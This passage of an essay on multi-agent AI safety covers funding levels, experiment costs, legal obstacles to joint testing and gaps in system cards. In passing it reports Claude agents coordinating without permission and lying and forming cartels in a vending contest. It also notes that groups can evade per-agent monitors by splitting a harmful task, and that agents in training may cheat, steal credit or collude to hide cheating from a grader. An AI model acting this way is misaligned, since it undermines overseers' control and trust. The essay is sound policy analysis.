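The Cooperative AI Foundation is the main organisation dedicated to this field. It awards research grants, selects PhD fellows each year and runs a summer school. In June 2026 it completed its first fellowship programme in Africa, and in September it appointed its first chief executive. Much of its funding goes to people early in their careers. This makes sense in a field with few established jobs, but it will take years to produce many senior researchers this way.

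Companies pay for some outside work too. The AI Safety Fund, established in 2023, has more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, one round gave more than $5 million to 11 projects, two of them about groups of agents. The University of Toronto is studying how agents punish one another for breaking rules, and the Institute for Decentralized AI is working on how to oversee a network without a central overseer. The Forum, an industry body, now runs the fund itself because the institute that used to manage it is closing down.

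Governments fund other university groups. ARIA supports the teams at Cambridge and Edinburgh that work on trust and security between agents. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models and also runs The Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and chose 60 projects, in fields ranging from mathematics to economics.

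Dedicated safety organisations may matter less than this list suggests. In the conference count, 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available had a known connection to such an organisation or funder, compared with five of nine in 2019. Most of the growth in safety research has come from researchers elsewhere, who choose topics with interesting questions and feasible experiments. If the same is true of multi-agent safety, making experiments easier could help the field as much as another round of grants.

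### Ten million dollars against 160 million

In July 2026, a month after the joint call opened, the non-profit Resolution announced a much larger grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation. Resolution works on the theory of alignment and on rigorous experiments, and uses AI to do some of the research. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in firm funding and another $52 million that depends on how many people Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs.

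| Funding | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving to Resolution | $108 million, plus up to $52 million | One organisation's alignment research |
| ARIA's Scaling Trust | £49.8 million | Secure agreements between agents |
| The joint call | Up to $10 million | Safety of agents with different owners |
| OpenAI to The Alignment Project | $7.5 million | Independent alignment research |
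| One round of the AI Safety Fund | More than $5 million | 11 projects, two on groups of agents |

The Resolution grant is 16 times as large as the joint call, and its conditional part alone is five times as large. This is the most extreme comparison available. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The joint call is larger than the $7.5 million that OpenAI promised in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. If ARIA's programme counts as multi-agent safety, the Resolution grant is only about twice as large as that programme and the joint call combined. However, most of ARIA's projects build tools for agents rather than study how large groups of them behave.

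The comparison also can't show that multi-agent research deserves more money. One grant supports a single organisation's staff and computers, while the other pays for many projects of one or two years. Some alignment research will help groups of agents, because many group failures start with an error by one agent. The totals leave out what companies spend internally, which may be more than all the public grants combined. A field can be small because funders have overlooked it or because it has few promising projects.

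The Alignment Project funded about 7 per cent of its applicants, and the AI Safety Fund accepted 11 of more than 100 proposals. These figures suggest that many researchers want to do safety work and can't get paid for it, but some of the rejected proposals were presumably weak. The number of proposals that funders judged good enough but couldn't fund would be better evidence. If the joint call's funders published that number, other donors would know whether to add money.

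The speed of funding also matters because models change every few months. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The joint call accepted applications for more than eight weeks before reviewers began deciding. That is normal for an open competition, and fairer to researchers the donor doesn't already know, but some applicants will have designed experiments around models that companies have since replaced.

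Resolution expects much more philanthropic money to come from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's stock market listing. If it does, researchers may soon find it harder to get access to the agents than to get funding.

### What outsiders can't get hold of

Anyone with a credit card can run experiments on released models. Ma and colleagues tested ten models from seven companies this way, and much of what is known about teams of agents comes from such tests. But a researcher with access only to a released model can't see how it was trained, or what happened when a company ran thousands of copies.

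Anderson cites as an example OpenAI's belief that training its models to work under a coordinating agent helped teach them to defer to other agents. Claude agents also coordinated without permission, so it would be useful to know whether Anthropic trains them the same way. Anderson thinks it probably does, but had no confirmation in August 2026. If this training is the main cause, developers can change it. The problem would be harder to fix if models learn to recruit one another because that helps them succeed at difficult tasks, since every developer rewards such success. Only the companies have the training records and earlier versions of the models needed to distinguish between these explanations.

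OpenAI invited outside investigators to look into the Hugging Face attack, but even they couldn't run the main model. In August, Anderson still couldn't tell how much alignment training the models involved had received.

Records become harder to share as the number of owners grows. Suppose each owner would agree to release its part of a conversation four times out of five, independently of the others. Researchers could then get the complete record of a conversation between two owners' agents 64 per cent of the time. With five owners this falls to 33 per cent, and with ten to 11 per cent. Researchers would have the least evidence about the systems with the most owners, which are the systems the joint call is about. Researchers could ask owners to agree in advance, as a condition of joining a platform, which would be much easier than asking after something has gone wrong.

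### The price of a crowd

The cost of an experiment grows faster than the number of agents, because agents read one another's messages. The table gives the cost of reading alone for a 100-round experiment repeated 30 times, at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. In each round, every agent posts a 200-token message and reads everyone else's.

| Agents | Tokens read per round | One run of 100 rounds | 30 runs |
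|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18,000 | $1.80 | $54 |
| 100 | 1,980,000 | $198 | $5,940 |
| 1,000 | 199,800,000 | $19,980 | $599,400 |

Running ten times as many agents costs about a hundred times as much. A student could pay for the first experiment, but the last experiment would use up most of the largest grant in the joint call. The real cost would be higher, because agents also write, use tools and reread old messages.

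Researchers can save money by limiting how many other agents each agent reads. If each of the 1,000 agents read only ten others, the 30 runs would cost about $6,000. This design is reasonable for studying how rumours spread between neighbours, but poor for studying a shared message board, where one agent's discovery can reach everyone at once.

The experiments show the difference in resources. Those that compared teams with single agents, or tested how ideas spread on a shared project, used at most 16 agents. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in a single test in July 2026, though it was not trying to study groups. Resolution plans to spend part of its grant on computing, and describes the difference in capital between non-profits and the leading companies as enormous. Cheaper models will help, but mainly with questions about those models, because the companies will by then be running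 larger groups of better agents.

### Rivals in the same test

Outside researchers can put released models from different companies in one environment, as the AI Village does, but there is little sign that rival companies have tested unreleased agents together. Such a test could find a dangerous combination of agents before customers do. It could also include the companies' own instructions and safeguards, which outsiders often can't see.

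Delaney and colleagues mention several possible obstacles, including competition law, which restricts what rivals may agree on or tell one another. This complicates research on collusion, because testing whether two online shops' agents would fix prices might require the shops to reveal how their agents set prices. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from sharing that kind of information. However, the law often allows rivals to cooperate when the public benefits, for example on technical standards, and the leading AI companies already discuss safety through the Frontier Model Forum. Delaney and colleagues give no case in which competition law stopped a test. It may be a real barrier, or an excuse for companies to avoid tests they would rather not run.

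Delaney and colleagues point out another legal worry, which may matter more. A company that studies how its models could be dangerous may later find it harder to claim that it didn't know. They were writing about experiments on deliberately misaligned models, but the same would apply to a joint test in which two companies' agents formed a cartel. Both companies would then know about the danger, and neither could fix it alone.

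The other obstacles they list are trade secrets and the work of coordinating researchers in several organisations. A neutral host, such as the government institutes that Hammond and colleagues suggested, would help with both. Ten companies would need 45 agreements to arrange tests in pairs, but only ten if each signed with a host instead. The host could give each company the record of its own agent and publish only the failures, so no company would have to show an unreleased model to a rival. The host would still need the companies' permission to run their agents against one another, and companies that expect to do badly have little reason to give it.

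### Almost nothing in the system cards

A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a new model and what risks it found. Customers, journalists and officials rely on system cards, so once a test appears in them, developers compete on it and have to explain it.

Model cards almost never include multi-agent tests. In August 2026, Anderson found two exceptions. The card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 includes some basic tests of what groups of agents can do, and some cards report results from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses. Neither measures how likely a thousand copies of a model are to help one another cheat.

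A lack of published results doesn't prove that nobody has tested groups of agents. A company may have tested them internally and decided not to publish, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. Monitoring has a similar gap. To Anderson's knowledge, all current methods examine each agent's actions separately, so a group can defeat them by dividing up a harmful task.

A developer could cheaply run and publish some of the missing tests. It already runs each new model through many long tasks, so it could repeat some of them with ten copies that share a folder, and report whether they cheated or ignored instructions more often than one copy did. The developer wouldn't need a rival's permission or have to reveal trade secrets. The tests would cover only groups with one owner, but customers would learn whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a team. Nobody seems to do this routinely,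 which suggests that cost and law are not the only reasons for the lack of published tests.

### The commercial case

Companies now sell teams of agents, so they have a commercial reason to keep those teams from jamming their own tools or losing their work. One might therefore expect companies to solve these problems without help from philanthropists. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic limits how far its agents can delegate, and when it found that certain training had made Claude lie and form cartels in the vending contest, it removed that training.

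This argument is strong for teams of agents with a single owner, but weaker when the harm is spread over many companies' customers. Suppose a failure in a market of agents would cause $100 million in total losses, and one developer could prevent it for $15 million. The developer could recover that cost if its customers would bear 20 per cent of the losses, but not if they would bear 10 per cent, because prevention would then be worth at most $10 million to them. A dominant developer therefore has more reason to prevent such failures than a small one, but a market in which most agents run on one company's models is also more exposed to a single flaw.

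Developers have the least commercial reason to study these risks when the harm falls on people who aren't their customers. For example, a seller may be happy with an agent that has learned to keep prices high, even though buyers pay more.

Commercial work on teams of agents can also create new dangers. Suppose a developer trains several agents on a shared task and rewards each for how much it seems to have contributed. Anderson warns that the agents may learn to claim credit for others' work, or to hide their own so that no other agent can steal it. If the developer uses another model to detect and punish this behaviour, but cheating still brings high rewards when it goes unnoticed, training may teach the agents to cheat more subtly or to help one another hide it from the grader. The team would then look better to the developer and do better on the tasks the developer sells, while becoming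 harder to oversee.

Companies have good reasons to make their own teams of agents reliable, so grants for that work would mostly fund what they would do anyway. They have much less reason to publish failures, let rivals test their agents, or measure how their products affect people who never bought them. Outside researchers have reason to study these things, but they can't do most of that work without the companies' agents and records. A funder that also builds agents, as Google DeepMind does, could give grant winners access to unreleased models and old logs as well as money, and that access might help them more than a larger grant.
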